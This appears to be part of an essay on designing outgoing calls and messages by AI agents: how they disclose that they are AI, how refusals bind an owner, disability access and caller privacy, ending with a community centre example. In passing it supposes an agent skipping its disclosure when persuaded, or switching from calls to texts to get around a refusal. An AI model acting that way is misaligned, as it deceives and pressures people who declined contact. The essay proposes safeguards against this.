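The calling software should play this opening itself before the model can speak, so that the model can't skip it to save time or because a user persuaded it to. The model still has to answer truthfully if someone later asks whether they are talking to a person. The opening should play again when the call passes to somebody new.

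Written messages need the same information, with the AI label in the sender's name, where it stays visible, as it does on an agent's tile in a meeting. When an agent writes from its owner's account, the message needs the label in its first line, or the reader will assume that the owner wrote it.

People contacted by an agent also have to be able to reach a human. From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will require companies with revenue above $500 million to connect a customer to a member of staff or arrange a callback within 15 minutes. Companies risk fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A private owner has no call centre, so the owner has to be the one available. An agent shouldn't phone anyone when its owner can't come to the phone. For example, it shouldn't call a list of plumbers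 while the owner is on a plane.

### A refusal that binds the owner

A refusal should apply to all of an owner's agents, not only the one that received it, because the owner may have several agents and any of them may get a new phone number. The gate should record the refusal under the owner's name and check it before every later output by any of that owner's agents, including those that use an outside calling service. Deleting the agent isn't enough to enforce a refusal because, according to the Grok Bot terms, scheduled routines may continue after the bot that ran them is deleted. A weekly call could therefore carry on after its owner thought it had ended.

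People may refuse by saying "take me off your list" or "no robots, please", or by being rude, and a program that recognises only "stop" will miss most refusals. A language model can recognise nearly all of them, and a key on the phone lets people refuse without relying on the model. The gate should treat doubtful cases as refusals, because a person can make the call instead if the gate is wrong, whereas a missed refusal means that the agent contacts someone again after they said no. A single hang-up is more ambiguous, since the line may have dropped, but two in a row are clear enough to count as a refusal.

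By default, a person's refusal to deal with an agent should cover calls, texts and private messages. Otherwise an agent that has to stop calling will start texting or messaging instead. The owner can still call personally for a good reason, such as a refund, because the person has refused the AI and not necessarily the owner. If the person later contacts the agent, it may answer, but a single question doesn't cancel the refusal.

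None of this helps a restaurant that wants no AI calls at all. It would have to refuse each owner separately, and each of the 200 people who want a table on Valentine's Day may have a different agent. To refuse them all at once, it would need a registry that all the providers check, like the US National Do Not Call Registry for sales calls. No such registry is known for AI agents.

A shared list of people who refuse AI calls would be hard to build safely, because anyone who wanted to annoy them could use it to find their numbers. Hashing the numbers would give little protection, since there are fewer than ten billion possible US numbers and a computer can try them all quickly. It would be safer to keep the list in one place and let approved gates look up one number at a time. The operator would have to check that each request to join comes from the phone being registered. Otherwise, a restaurant's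 rival could register its number and make it lose bookings. Phone numbers also change hands, so an entry should expire when its number is reassigned. The United States has had a database of reassigned numbers since 2021 that the operator could use to check for this.

A business should have options besides accepting or refusing AI agents outright. A restaurant might accept them only between three and five, when the kitchen is quiet, or send them to its booking page.

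### People who can't say no

An announcement in a public hall reaches people who had no chance to refuse it. A mute switch by the door helps people standing near it, but someone at the back, or a patient in a waiting room who doesn't want to lose their place in the queue, still has to listen. European law probably adds little protection. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI may not apply, because a one-way announcement is hardly an interaction. Imitating a real person's voice, however, would bring in the separate rules on deepfakes.

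When people can't refuse an agent's announcements, its owner has to do some of the refusing for them by limiting what it announces. The agent should announce only things that most of the people present need to know and that can't be sent to them more quietly. A notice on the wall can explain that an AI assistant sometimes makes announcements, and give the name and phone number of the person responsible. People can then complain instead of refusing. The owner should give a complaint from a room more weight than one from a chat, because most people in the room won't bother to look for the number.

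An employee who answers the phone, such as a receptionist, can't refuse calls from AI agents if the employer wants the business they bring. She should at least be free to end a call when the agent repeats itself or keeps asking after she has said no. The employer has to tell her so, because she may not dare to otherwise.

### Hang-ups, disability and privacy

Owners have a practical reason to dislike disclosure. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers. The best experiment on this is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or from people. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as skilled employees. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more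 than 79.7%, and customers were curter and thought it knew less.

The loss was evidently large, and it came more from prejudice about the chatbot's competence than from anything the chatbot did. But the figure also shows how many people would have decided differently if they had known, which is a strong reason to tell them. These were also sales calls, and a restaurant has more reason to stay on the line with a customer who wants a table. Luo and colleagues found a weaker effect among customers who had dealt with AI before, so it may well have shrunk since.

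Being hung up on is much more serious for someone who can't use the phone without an agent. Deaf people have had this problem for decades with relay services, in which an operator reads aloud what the caller types, because businesses often mistook these calls for telemarketing. US disability rules now require businesses open to the public to treat relay calls like any others. AI agents have no such protection. In 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption from some robocall rules for people who use AI to speak on the phone because of a disability, but no final rule is known.

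Loosemore, who suggested that accepting an agent's call might be a reasonable adjustment, also worries that people "trying it on" with AI agents will use British equality law as a weapon. His worry is fair, since a business can't check who needs an agent and shouldn't ask. The simplest answer is for businesses to refuse all agents only if they offer another route that works for a person who can't speak, such as a staffed chat. A shared record would need the same exception. Some people will abuse the exception, but that seems better than leaving a disabled customer with no way to reach a pharmacy.

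Disclosure can also reveal too much about the user. If an agent booking a haircut says "I'm calling for Anna Berg, who can't speak," it tells a stranger about Anna's health unnecessarily. The agent only has to say that it is an AI calling for a customer. As more people use such agents for convenience, using one will reveal less about a person's health.

Whether an agent should have to give its owner's name depends on the call. A shop needs the name to take an order, but a clinic doesn't need it to answer a question about the price of an abortion or an HIV test, and a person asking the same thing could stay anonymous. The agent could instead give a reference number that its provider can trace to the owner. The clinic could still complain, and its refusal would still bind the owner, without anyone there learning who had asked. US rules may not allow this, because they require calls with an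 artificial voice to include the name of whoever is responsible. For calls like the one to the clinic, the owner's loss of privacy outweighs the protection this rule gives the recipient, and a regulator could accept a traceable number instead.

The purpose of the call can be just as private, and a flatmate may answer. The agent should open by saying the call is about a class or an appointment, and leave the details until the right person is on the line.

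### The centre's opening line and refusal rule

The manager hasn't let the centre's assistant phone anyone because she didn't know which members had given their numbers for that purpose. In June she adds a question to the renewal form, and 11 of the 25 dancers agree to calls from an AI assistant if a class changes on the day. For those 11 numbers, she sets outgoing calls to "ask", with a limit of one call per change. The assistant doesn't record calls, so the opening of each call doesn't mention recording.

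"Hello, this is an AI assistant calling for the community centre about a class. Say stop and we won't call again, or press zero to reach our office."

The AI disclosure takes about ten seconds, and the phone software plays it before the assistant can speak. The manager also writes down what happens when somebody refuses.

| Part of the rule | What the centre does |
|---|---|
| What counts | "Stop", the nine key, two hang-ups in a row, or any other sign that the person doesn't want these calls |
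| What it covers | Calls, texts and private messages from every agent that works for the centre |
| When it starts | Before the call ends |
| What the gate records | The number, the date and the channel, but no reason |
| What staff may do | Phone or write themselves about a class the person has booked |
| Who can undo it | The person, by telling a member of staff |
| In the hall | A notice by the door with the manager's name and number; one complaint pauses announcements until she has dealt with it |

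Two weeks later the dance teacher falls ill, and the manager approves the calls. An elderly man answers the seventh call, listens to the opening and says that he won't have robots ringing his house. The assistant apologises and hangs up, and the gate blocks the number. The deputy sees the refusal, looks up the number and finds that it belongs to a dancer who agreed to the calls herself. She may be about to set out for a class that isn't happening.

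He rings the house. The man turns out to be her father-in-law, who is much friendlier to the deputy and passes on the message. The next day she gives the centre her mobile number and agrees to calls on it, but the landline stays blocked.
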